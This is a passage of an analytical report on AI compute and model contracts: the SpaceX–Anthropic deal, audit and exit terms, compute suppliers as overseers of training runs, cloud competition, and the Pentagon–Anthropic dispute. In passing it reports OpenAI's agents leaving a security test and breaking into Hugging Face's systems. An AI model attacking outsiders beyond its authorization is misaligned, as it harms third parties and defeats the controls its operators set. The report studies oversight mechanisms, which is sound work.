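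SpaceX doesn't seem eager to end the deal. Musk told employees that renting computing power to rivals was more lucrative than using it for SpaceX's own products, according to a New York Times report summarized in *SpaceX-Aktie* on the German site finanzen.net. In November he said Anthropic had told him it was "extremely likely" to keep renting and might want another 10 gigawatts, but IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* notes that there is no contract for this.

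### SpaceX's reasons for not filing the contract

On 29 May 2026, the SEC's staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the Anthropic agreements with its prospectus. Companies don't normally have to file contracts they make in the ordinary course of business, but they must file any that their business is "substantially dependent" on.

SpaceX replied on 1 June that it didn't depend on Anthropic in this sense. Cape Fear Advisors quote SpaceX's argument that the capacity "would easily be redeployed" if the agreements ended, because chips for frontier AI were scarce. SpaceX could rent it to somebody else or use it for its own models. SpaceX also said that a right to leave on 90 days' notice, without adverse contractual consequences, was inconsistent with substantial dependence.

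The first argument is reasonable while the shortage lasts, and the Google contract, signed four days later, supports it. But 325,000 chips are a lot to rent out again at once. Cape Fear Advisors point out in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* that the agreement was worth about $15 billion a year to a company whose total revenue in 2025 was $18.7 billion. The second argument has weakened since June because neither side can now give notice before 2027.

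The exit clause thus helped SpaceX to avoid filing the contract. Its investors learned the price and the notice period, but SpaceX did not have to disclose what Anthropic may run on the machines, who may inspect them or when SpaceX may switch them off. The redeployment argument also weakens Anthropic's bargaining position, because a threat to leave won't win a developer better audit rights if the supplier can redeploy the capacity within weeks.

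### Can SpaceX reclaim the compute if Claude harms humanity?

A post by Musk led many people to believe that the contract contains such a right. On the day of the announcement, he wrote on X that SpaceX would provide compute to AI companies "taking the right steps" to ensure that AI is good for humanity, and that it reserved the right to "reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity" (quoted in Willison, *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, 2026). *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the press release did not mention this right and that it was unclear whether the contract did, but *Musk Once Slammed Anthropic As A Threat to Civilisation* (NDTV, 2026) reported that the contract "allegedly includes a 'Humanity Clause'".

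In their filings, SpaceX (in May and June) and Anthropic (in October) describe exit terms that allow termination on notice, and neither mentions a condition about harm. The full agreements might still contain one, but a post on X is poor evidence that they do.

SpaceX would need the harm clause only to reclaim the compute during the initial periods or with less than 90 days' notice. After those periods, it can reclaim the compute on 90 days' notice for any reason, including a belief that Claude is dangerous or a wish to train Grok. Musk gave a purely commercial reason on 28 May, when he wrote that SpaceX might need the capacity back "if compute gets super tight".

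If the parties did write such a clause, Musk's wording would be nearly useless in a dispute. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they harmed a company, but it would be a stretch to say they harmed humanity. Willison presumes that Musk would decide, and calls this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic. A workable clause would name the events that trigger it, such as a model attacking outsiders' systems without authorization, and let an independent expert decide whether one had happened.

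Willison also noticed that, the night before the announcement, xAI had given its own API customers about two weeks' notice that it would retire several models. Anthropic, which was about to pay $1.25 billion a month, received 90 days' notice.

### Contracts without an easy exit

Anthropic's agreement with Amazon sets a minimum spend, whereas the SpaceX figure is a ceiling. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, according to its October filing, which the Hindustan Times quotes. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* describes these terms from an earlier, confidential draft of the filing.

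| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Period | If Anthropic wants less |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from January and March 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Pays the shortfall |
| Google | At least $111.1 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Pays the shortfall |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Can cancel only if Microsoft fails to correct a material breach |

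If Anthropic used only $80 billion of Amazon's services by 2036, it would still owe Amazon the other $30 billion. Its payments to Amazon average about $920 million a month, less than a third of the SpaceX fee. But the $110 billion it must pay Amazon is five to eight times the $13–22 billion that SpaceX can count on from December.

Long commitments benefit Anthropic because they make Amazon less likely to take the chips away or triple the price. The published figures don't make clear how far the contract limits Amazon's right to do either. But Anthropic loses most of its bargaining power once it signs. Suppose an inspection in 2029 finds that Amazon's staff can access model weights they have no reason to touch. Anthropic can complain, but it can't credibly threaten to take its business elsewhere if it has to pay Amazon anyway.

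A developer making a commitment of this kind should therefore tie its audit right to the payments before it signs. The contract could treat a serious security failure as a material breach, give the supplier 30 days to correct it, and reduce the developer's minimum spend if the supplier doesn't. Microsoft's contract already has an exception for uncorrected material breaches, but whether it applied would largely depend on whether the parties had agreed that poor security counts as one.

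### What the developer can demand

Google's contract with SpaceX shows what delivery terms a strong buyer can obtain. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029. According to Cape Fear Advisors in an earlier part of the same series, the contract let Google leave or take fewer chips at a proportionately lower fee if SpaceX missed the 30 September delivery deadline and a one-month grace period. Either party may end the contract on 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026.

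The choice between cancelling and taking fewer chips is useful because a developer that receives 90% of its order probably doesn't want to cancel. If cancelling were its only right, it would have to pay in full or start again. *SpaceX-Aktie* puts Google's payments at $800 million a month, not $920 million. A delivery about 13% short could explain the lower figure, but so could a later amendment or a journalist's rounding.

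The developer needs a promise about working capacity over time as well as delivery, because a training run uses thousands of chips together and one faulty chip can interrupt the others. If a contract counts a cluster as available whenever 95% of its chips respond, a developer whose job needs all of them could pay for weeks of capacity it can't use properly. The contract could instead count the hours in which the cluster completes an agreed test job at an agreed speed.

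The weights of a frontier model are worth far more to a thief than most of what customers store in a data centre. Google keeps ownership of its models and data under the SpaceX contract, according to Asianet Newsable. Ownership would help Google in court after a theft, but it wouldn't prevent one. To protect its weights, a developer would want encryption with keys that the supplier doesn't hold, a log of everyone who enters the building or connects to the machines, and the right to send its own people to try to break in. Some newer chips can keep data encrypted while processing it, a technique called confidential computing.

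An ordinary SOC 2 report is a weak substitute because it seldom covers attacks by foreign intelligence services. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the think tank RAND, proposes five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker a developer should be able to resist. A contract could name one of these levels and require an outside test against it each year.

The supplier can also learn about the customer's work less directly, from its chip usage. SpaceX can see when 100,000 chips start running at full capacity without reading Anthropic's files, and its Grok team would like to know that a rival has begun a large training run. A confidentiality clause should therefore cover usage records as well as data, and keep both from anyone who works on the supplier's own models.

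### What the supplier can demand

Cloud companies use acceptable-use policies to restrict what customers may do with their services. AWS's policy forbids, among other things, illegal or fraudulent activity and attacks on other people's systems, and its customer agreement allows it to suspend customers who break these rules.

AWS used these rights against Parler, a social network, in January 2021, after finding posts that encouraged violence. Parler asked a federal court in Seattle to restore the service, arguing that it was entitled to 30 days' notice. The judge refused because the contract let AWS act immediately in response to a breach, and Parler had not denied being in breach. A developer on similar terms could also lose its computing access immediately after a breach, even if ordinary termination required a long notice period.

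A developer therefore has good reason to negotiate the grounds for immediate suspension as hard as the notice period. It could ask the supplier to isolate the offending job and leave the rest running. If a training experiment goes wrong on 500 chips, the supplier has little reason to shut down the 50,000 others serving customers.

Safety testing can conflict with these policies. To find out whether a model can hack, a developer has to let it attack something. AWS permits customers to run certain security tests on their own AWS systems without asking first, but an agent that leaves the test and attacks an outsider, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, clearly exceeds that permission. The compute agreement should allow dangerous-capability tests in an isolated network and state whom the developer must call, and how fast, if a model gets out of that network.

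Suppliers usually promise not to look at customers' content, so they need other evidence of a breach. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, but only after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft said it had not opened the ministry's content. It knew from the newspaper's reporting what to look for, and it relied on its own business records, including records of the ministry's storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services.

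### Could a supplier require safety tests?

A supplier could make tests a condition of renting out its compute. Musk did something loosely similar before the deal, when he spent time with senior members of Anthropic's team and came away "impressed". This was only a conversation, and outsiders don't know what he asked, but it shows that a supplier may care about a customer's safety practices and that a developer will answer questions about them if it wants the chips enough.

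A contractual version would need someone to run the tests. A cloud platform that sells access to a model, as Bedrock does, can at least send it questions. A company that only rents out chips cannot do this by default and may have nobody who could interpret the answers. It would do better to ask for an independent evaluator's certificate that names the model snapshot and the tests. The company could then check that the certificate exists without seeing the developer's secrets.

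The harder problem is that enforcing the agreement can put a supplier's revenue at risk. If Anthropic failed to produce a certificate in 2027, SpaceX could enforce the clause and put $3.1 billion a month at risk, or it could grant another extension. Most companies would grant the extension. A supplier might also fear that if it tests a model and misses something, a victim will sue it for negligence, and that it would be harder to blame if it had never tested the model. Without a law that also binds its competitors, a supplier has little commercial reason to insist on such terms.

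### Compute suppliers as intermediaries for oversight

Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues proposed such a law in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They argue that compute suppliers should help regulators oversee AI by securing the infrastructure, keeping records, verifying what customers do and acting against those who break the rules. The proposal appeals to regulators because a large training run needs many advanced chips in one place, and relatively few companies can supply them.

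Heim and colleagues argue that suppliers can estimate a workload's type and how much computation it uses, largely from information they already have. The signals below show how this could work.

| What the supplier can see | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Invoices | The number and type of chips, the hours and so the most computation the customer could have done |
| Power use | Long periods at a steady high level suggest training; a daily rise and fall suggests serving users |
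| Traffic between chips | Heavy, regular exchanges across the whole cluster suggest one large training run |
| Account details | Who is paying, and from which country |

Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second. Together they can do at most 10^20 operations a second. At that rate, they would reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law on frontier developers, in 10^6 seconds, or just under 12 days. Real training runs achieve less than the maximum, and at 40% of it, reaching the threshold would take 29 days. The supplier could tell from its invoices alone that a two-week rental might have crossed the threshold, and could use power records to judge whether it probably had.

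These records wouldn't show whether the resulting model is safe, what data the developer used or whether it trained one large model or several smaller ones. Finding that out requires access to the model or the developer's records. The supplier's information is most useful for helping a regulator work out whom to ask.

A contract could put part of the proposal into effect without waiting for a law. A clause might work as follows, with invented figures:

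1. The developer tells the supplier before it starts a training run that it expects to exceed 10^26 operations.
2. Before it serves the resulting model from the supplier's machines, it provides a certificate from an evaluator that both sides have approved.
3. The supplier keeps records of chips, hours and power for five years. It releases them only to that evaluator or to a regulator with legal authority to ask.
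4. If the certificate is more than 30 days late, the supplier may refuse capacity for new training runs. It keeps serving existing models unless the evaluator finds an urgent danger.
5. The supplier's staff who handle this information do not work on its own models.

The fourth step protects the developer's customers. If the supplier could only switch everything off, it would hesitate to enforce the clause, and if it did, the bank would lose its chatbot over a late certificate for a model it had never used.

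Developers can object that even summary records are sensitive, because a rival who knew the size and date of a training run could guess when the next model will arrive. Encryption doesn't solve this, because the supplier can still see how much power the machines use. The records could go to the evaluator without passing through the supplier's commercial staff, but someone in the data centre will always know roughly how busy the machines are.

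The objection is stronger when the supplier competes with the developer. SpaceX, Google, Amazon and Microsoft all develop their own models, and some also invest in the developers they supply. A supplier could use a safety clause to delay a competitor's launch, or overlook a failure by a developer it has invested in. An independent evaluator would reduce both risks, as long as the supplier can't choose the evaluator alone. CoreWeave would be a better intermediary than SpaceX in this respect, because its main business is selling computing capacity.

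Google and SpaceX can train on their own machines, so a rule that relies on outside suppliers would miss them. Anthropic is moving part of the way in that direction. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* describes a strategy the company calls Anthropic Direct, in which it leases chips itself and places them in dedicated data centres that others operate for it. The owner of the building might see the power use, and the company that leases out the chips might see nothing after delivery, so neither would have complete information. A regulator would have to put the same reporting duty on the developer directly. A developer can also divide its work among suppliers so that none of them sees the total, though splitting a single large training run between distant sites is difficult.

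In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report certain large training runs by those customers. The reporting requirement was based on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

### Public compute with conditions

Governments that lend public supercomputers can set conditions without worrying about lost sales. In 2024, the European Commission's Large AI Grand Challenge awarded four start-ups a total of eight million hours of chip time on European supercomputers. In return, the winners had to release their models under an open-source licence for non-commercial use or publish their research findings.

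Those conditions concern openness, but a government could require safety tests in the same way. It might reserve 2% of the award, or 160,000 chip-hours in the European case, for an independent evaluator. It might also hold back the last quarter of the award until the evaluator had received a working copy of the model. This would suit universities and start-ups, which often can't pay for evaluations themselves.

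It would have little effect on frontier developers, because they don't need the chips. The 325,000 chips that Anthropic was renting from SpaceX in June could supply eight million chip-hours in about 25 hours.

### The expert panel in the Microsoft and OpenAI agreement

In one case, OpenAI and its largest compute supplier agreed to let outsiders judge a model. Their October 2025 agreement required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means an AI system as capable as people across most kinds of work.

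OpenAI was to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research would also end then, or in 2030 if that came first. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to dispute it, so neither was a suitable judge. Safety tests raise the same problem because the developer wants to pass and the supplier may want an excuse to leave or raise the price.

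But the companies' announcement did not explain who would choose the experts, what they would examine or how they would define AGI. A panel with a week of black-box access might reach a very different conclusion from one with six months and the training records. Apollo and METR had to negotiate the same questions with OpenAI, but these questions are much harder to settle once billions of dollars depend on the answer.

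The panel has since lost most of its importance. In April 2026, the companies amended the agreement so that OpenAI's revenue-share payments run until 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of its technical progress. Their announcement did not mention the panel, and it is unclear whether the panel still has a role under the contract.

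## How does market power decide which terms a customer gets?

Large customers usually get better terms than small ones, but bargaining power alone doesn't seem to explain this. Economic theory suggests that a powerful supplier should charge more but still sell any contract term that customers value above its cost. In practice, suppliers refuse many such terms, and their reasons help to predict which customers can persuade them to agree.

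### Why even a monopolist should sell an audit right

Imagine that only one developer sells a model good enough for the software firm's banking chatbot. The firm would pay up to $1 million a year for it, and an audit right would be worth another $50,000. Granting the right would cost the developer $20,000 in staff time. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Without the audit right | With it |
|---|---|---|
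| Highest price the firm would pay | $1,000,000 | $1,050,000 |
| Developer's cost | $400,000 | $420,000 |
| Developer's profit | $600,000 | $630,000 |

The monopolist earns $30,000 more by granting the audit right. If several developers competed, the price would fall towards cost, and the firm would rather pay $420,000 with the right than $400,000 without it. So the contract should contain the right in both cases, and competition should only change who keeps the gain. If the right cost the developer $80,000, even a powerful customer would do better to ask for a discount instead.

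Few lawyers who negotiate contracts would say that bargaining power affects only price. Choi and Triantis (2012), in *The Effect of Bargaining Power on Contract Design*, take the lawyers' experience seriously and look for reasons why power might also affect terms.

### Why suppliers refuse terms that customers would pay for

A customer will pay more for an audit right only if it can tell a useful one from an empty one. OpenAI's and Anthropic's data addenda both promise audits, for example, but a reader has to look closely to see that OpenAI may often send a summary instead. Schwartz and Wilde (1979), in *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information*, argued that a market can work even if many customers never compare terms, depending on whether enough others do and whether suppliers can tell the two groups apart.

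Suppose a developer has 100 customers and earns $100,000 from each, and that an audit right would cost it $20,000 per customer. A rival offers the right without charging more. If 30 customers would compare terms and leave, the developer earns $8 million by matching the rival and $7 million by refusing. If only 10 would leave, refusing earns it $9 million. The break-even point is 20 customers. Below that, the developer earns more by refusing the right to all 100, even though it has a competitor.

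A supplier may also worry about precedent. The bank's $50,000 covers the cost of its own audit, but if 40 other customers hear about the deal and insist on the same right without paying extra, the developer loses $800,000 on them. It will be more willing to make a concession if it can keep the terms confidential, or if the customer has a special status that the others can't claim.

Differences between customers cause problems even when everyone understands the terms. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, showed that a monopolist selling one version to everybody chooses its quality to suit the marginal customer, who is only just willing to buy, though the average customer may want something quite different.

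For example, 60 small firms would each pay $100,000 for a model and only $1,000 for an audit right. Another 40 customers, all banks, would pay $150,000 for the model and $50,000 for the right, which costs the developer $10,000 per customer. If we ignore its other costs and assume that it must offer everyone the same contract at the same price, it has four options:

| Contract and price | Buyers | Profit |
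|---|---|---|
| No audit right, $100,000 | 100 | $10.0 million |
| No audit right, $150,000 | 40 | $6.0 million |
| Audit right, $101,000 | 100 | $9.1 million |
| Audit right, $200,000 | 40 | $7.6 million |

The developer leaves the right out, although it would be worth $2.06 million to the customers and cost only $1 million. If the developer could sell the right separately to the banks, it would earn an extra $1.6 million. We would therefore expect an "enterprise" tier with better terms. The developer also has a reason to keep the cheaper tier's terms poor, so that banks don't choose that tier instead.

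A developer can't always tell which customers are likely to claim damages. Those who push hardest for unlimited damages may be the most likely to claim them, so the developer may refuse everyone. Choi and Triantis discuss this kind of private information, among other problems. It probably affects liability terms more than, say, notice periods, whose cost the developer can work out in advance.

Legal fees also affect which terms a customer gets. If the two sides together spend $40,000 negotiating an audit right that creates $30,000 of value a year, the negotiation is worthwhile for a three-year contract but not for a one-year contract. The cost of negotiating grows slowly with the size of the deal, so we would expect suppliers to refuse to negotiate deals below some minimum size, however much competition they face.

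### What cloud customers obtained

Cloud contracts offer a test because they raised most of the same issues a decade earlier. *Negotiating Cloud Contracts* (Hon, Millard and Walden, 2012) reports findings by researchers at Queen Mary University of London from late 2010 to early 2012. The researchers confidentially interviewed more than 20 sources, including cloud suppliers, customers and law firms, for at least an hour each, and also used accounts that people gave at conferences.

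Customers argued most about the supplier's liability, followed by service levels. Security and privacy, exit terms, intellectual property and the supplier's power to change the service also came up often. Liability was the hardest term to change. Many suppliers began by excluding it almost entirely, and even large customers struggled to get them to accept liability for a meaningful sum. Some customers did obtain a higher cap or an exception for particular losses, and some obtained notice of changes or more time to retrieve their data. Suppliers resisted individual inspections of data centres and preferred to offer certificates instead.

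Governments and financial institutions got the best terms. Their contracts were large, and the supplier could use their well-known names to attract other customers. They often had their own standard terms, and they could cite rules that barred them from signing without certain rights, such as audit rights for a bank and its regulator. Systems integrators, which assemble IT services for other companies, could also get better terms than a single customer could, because they bought for many. Small customers mostly accepted the supplier's click-through terms.

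This fits several of the predictions, including the size threshold and the advantage of a special status. For example, a supplier can grant an audit to a bank because of the bank's regulator and still refuse one to a retailer. The difficulty over liability also fits the idea that suppliers fear costs they can't see. But the interviews can't show how often customers succeed, because the researchers chose people who knew about negotiated deals rather than a random sample.

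Market share seems to affect contract terms less than one might expect. Marotta-Wurgler (2008), in *Competition and the Quality of Standard Form Contracts*, compared 647 software licences and found similar terms among companies with large and small market shares, and in concentrated and competitive parts of the industry. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, suggest why. They followed the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence, far below the 20% in the example above. A bank's lawyers do read contracts, but the software firm's engineers may have chosen the model before the lawyers see the contract.

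Cloud suppliers' standard terms changed slowly. *Contracts for Clouds, Revisited* (Michels, Millard and Turton, 2020) reviewed the contracts for 40 cloud services and still found broad exclusions and limits on liability. In early 2025, the law firm Travers Smith told customers in a note, *Cloud services*, that there was typically "very little room for significant negotiation".

### The UK's cloud investigation

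The most detailed official inquiry into cloud competition, by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), concluded that competition in cloud services is "not working well" (*Summary of final decision*, 2025). AWS and Microsoft each account for 30–40% of UK customers' spending (BTW Media, *CMA pushes SMS status for AWS and Microsoft in UK cloud probe*, 2025). Google has 5–10%, and fewer than 1% of customers switch supplier in a year (TechRadar, *UK looks to stop "harmful" cloud domination by AWS, Microsoft*).

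Economists often measure a market's concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. The 2023 US merger guidelines classify a market with a total above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The UK cloud market's total is at least 30² + 30² + 5² = 1,825, and could be well over 3,000.

The switching rate probably matters more for terms than the score does. Schwartz and Wilde's mechanism requires customers who compare terms and can leave. A cloud customer that reads every clause but would need two years to move its systems has little influence on the next version of the contract.

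In July 2025 the CMA recommended considering whether AWS and Microsoft have "strategic market status", a legal label that lets it impose conduct rules on a company. It has not applied that label to either company's cloud business. On 31 March 2026, it accepted non-binding commitments from both, as Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation* describes. The CMA promised a review after six months in *Actions on cloud and business software through the UK digital markets competition regime*.

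That review came on 16 October. The CMA reported that the two companies had removed data transfer fees for customers who switch supplier, begun to connect their data centres with rivals, starting with Google, and introduced AI tools that automate parts of a move. It asked for further work on tools that control who may log in to which system, because these often tie a customer to one cloud. The CMA began collecting evidence on this from developers on 19 November (*Business software and cloud services*, 2026). Its next update is due in spring 2027.

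Microsoft welcomed what it described as an acknowledgement by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that its position in cloud doesn't justify designation, according to The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft's business software grip*. The CMA's wording is more cautious, and it is keeping a full investigation under review. It has also proposed to designate Microsoft in business software, including the Copilot AI assistant, and must decide by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026).

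The steps the CMA reported could help customers obtain audit rights or changes to liability caps, because a supplier has more reason to negotiate with a customer who can leave. None of the steps provides these terms by itself.

### How concentrated is the market for models?

The market for models is also concentrated, but its customers seem to switch providers much more often. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on language models through APIs, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Those three shares alone give a value of 2,770 on the index. Menlo's figures for 2023 were 50% for OpenAI and 12% for Anthropic. Shares could hardly have changed so fast if fewer than 1% of customers switched each year, though new customers account for part of the change.

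Menlo's estimates are now a year old. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to $16.8 billion, which thezvi considers disappointing by the company's standards. He believes Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI and others because of the relative quality of their models, and he also mentions how long Anthropic retains data from Fable 5. If he is right that the retention period mattered, a contract term lost Anthropic some business, though he doesn't estimate how much.

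Developers buy from a small group of companies too. In the October version of its prospectus, Anthropic warned that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had at times been unable to meet demand, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports. The three cloud companies in that headline have at least four different relationships with Anthropic:

| | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
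|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier: Anthropic's minimum spending | $110 billion to 2036 | $114.5 billion to 2033 | $44.9 billion |
| Reseller of Claude | Through Bedrock | Through Google Cloud | Through Azure |
| Investor | About $18 billion, and up to $15 billion more | About $23 billion, and up to $20 billion more | Up to $5 billion, announced in 2025 |
| Rival | Nova models | Gemini models | MAI models and Copilot |

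The minimums for Google and Microsoft are higher than in the draft that the press quoted earlier in October.

Amazon and Google brought in 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales, according to the prospectus. With Microsoft, the share was 48% in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion of $16.3 billion, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic's fees to sales partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. If nearly all of this went to the three cloud companies, they kept around 35 cents of every dollar that customers paid them for Claude.

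*Where Dependence Sits* (April 2026), a comparison by the law firm BCLP, noted no widely reported revenue-sharing arrangements between Anthropic and Amazon, and described Anthropic as having kept more independence than OpenAI. The fees weaken that contrast. The contrast is stronger for intellectual property. Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including the right to build it into its own products, while Amazon had no comparable rights from Anthropic.

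The investments give the cloud companies less control than their size suggests. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), strategic partners mainly hold shares without ordinary votes, while the founders' single special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The cloud companies' influence comes mostly from the contracts. Hindustan Times reports Anthropic's warning that these companies have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms" and could favour their own models, and that moving its work elsewhere would be "costly" and "time-consuming".

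Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had raised similar concerns in a January 2025 report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, based on information the agency had required from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic. The report found that the cloud companies had obtained equity, shares of revenue, and some consultation, control or exclusivity rights, and that the developers had to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud. Staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch clouds and could give the cloud companies technical and business information that others lacked. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

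AWS, the reseller, is important enough to Anthropic to negotiate an audit right for Bedrock's customers, as the systems integrators sometimes did. But AWS earns a fee on Claude, rents Anthropic the chips that run it and owns part of Anthropic, so it has little to gain from a public finding that the model performs badly. A bank that relies on AWS to check Anthropic should ask what AWS tests.

### What limits a developer's power

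Competition between close rivals has clearly affected prices. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5, its September model, costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5 because of a lower price and better efficiency. Contract terms have changed much less. OpenAI and Anthropic still have the same liability cap, and neither gives customers a standard right to audit a model's behaviour. This is roughly what one would expect if customers compare prices and test scores but few compare contracts.

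A shortage of compute also weakens customers' bargaining power. Anthropic says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". It loses little when a customer leaves over an audit clause if another is waiting for the same capacity. That may change, since Anthropic also warns that its margins may shrink as new hardware arrives before the revenue to pay for it, and a supplier with idle chips has more reason to discuss terms. A customer with a flexible schedule might do better to sign a short contract now and negotiate a longer one when capacity is easier to find.

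Open-weight models also limit the power of closed developers. A bank that runs one has a permanent snapshot of the model and white-box access to it without asking anyone. It still can't see the training records, and it usually has nobody to claim from when the model fails. Menlo estimated that open models accounted for only about 11% of companies' language model use in 2025, down from 19% a year earlier, so most customers evidently preferred closed models despite their terms.

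Using more than one supplier helps both customers and developers negotiate. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and it can leave its agreement with SpaceX on 90 days' notice. According to thezvi, it also held more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it can afford to refuse a bad offer. Its minimum commitments to the three cloud companies, about $269 billion in total, make refusing harder. A software firm that has already tested a second model can likewise threaten to move its traffic next month, unless it has a minimum commitment of its own.

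### When the buyer has the power

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is about as powerful as a customer can be. In its dispute with Anthropic, it used that power to seek fewer restrictions on how it could use the company's model.

According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarized in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. In July, Anthropic and the department signed a $200 million contract. In September, as they discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform, the department insisted that it be allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

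Talks collapsed early in 2026. In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, Reuters reported, citing the prospectus. On 4 March, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The designations barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

The department argues that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. He added that the department's supply chain consists largely of companies that develop weapons (quoted in Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). His description doesn't match Anthropic's account that only two restrictions remained. Michael may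 have been describing Anthropic's ordinary terms, while the petition describes what the company offered in the talks.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei accepts that the military must make operational decisions, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. He says the two exceptions concern broad areas of use, and that current AI systems aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic argues that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety.

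Courts have split on the two designations. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one as a violation of the First Amendment. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block tasks the department considered authorized. The judges had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that its motives didn't matter under this law.

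Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court relied instead on the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply altered updates. A contract that let the department keep a tested snapshot and approve each update would have partly addressed that concern. It wouldn't have removed refusals already in the model, which seem to have been the department's main complaint.

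Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably grant one, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

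The department's power came from its ability to tell other companies not to use Anthropic, which could hurt Anthropic much more than losing the department's own spending. Anthropic earned $4.6 billion in 2025, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was taking in $200 million roughly every 26 hours. Anthropic says the department's pressure on other companies has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, a figure that no court has tested. Even so, the department didn't obtain the last two concessions, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

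The dispute also affects customers who have nothing to do with the military. If the software firm sells chatbots to both the bank and a defence contractor, it may need a second model for the contractor's defence work.

### Who has obtained what

Most of the evidence on cloud contracts comes from Hon, Millard and Walden's interviews. There is less evidence on AI contracts because most negotiated agreements are confidential, and the public learns about them mainly through disputes and securities filings.

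| Customer | Terms it has been shown to obtain | Gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Small business on standard terms | Audits of data handling; damages capped at a year's fees | How often suppliers agree to any change |
| Large company | Cloud: sometimes a higher liability cap, notice of changes or longer access to data. AI: up to 76 days' notice for Cursor | Any right to audit or test a model's behaviour |
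| Bank or other regulated firm | Cloud: audit rights in some contracts | Whether AI developers let such audits cover the model as well as data and security |
| Systems integrator or reseller | Cloud: more changes than a single customer. AI: fees and a view of Anthropic's commercial terms | Whether it passes any rights to its own customers |
| Cloud company that invests in a developer | Microsoft: rights to OpenAI's technology (BCLP). Amazon and Google: large minimum commitments from Anthropic | Whether it may inspect safety testing, and whether it does |
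| Developer that rents compute | Delivery deadlines and 90 days' notice | Rights to inspect the supplier's security |
| US Department of Defense | An offer to drop all but two restrictions, by Anthropic's account (The Vanguard USA) | Whether it asked for audits, fixed snapshots or control over updates |

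## What have regulators, public buyers and groups of customers secured?

European banks have some of the strongest audit rights of any ordinary customer, because EU law bars them from signing certain technology contracts without such rights. Groups of customers have made audits cheaper by sharing them, and public buyers have drafted their own contract clauses. Newer laws require AI developers to accept outside scrutiny, but the results mostly go to authorities or the public, and customers gain very little they can enforce.

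### What a bank must demand

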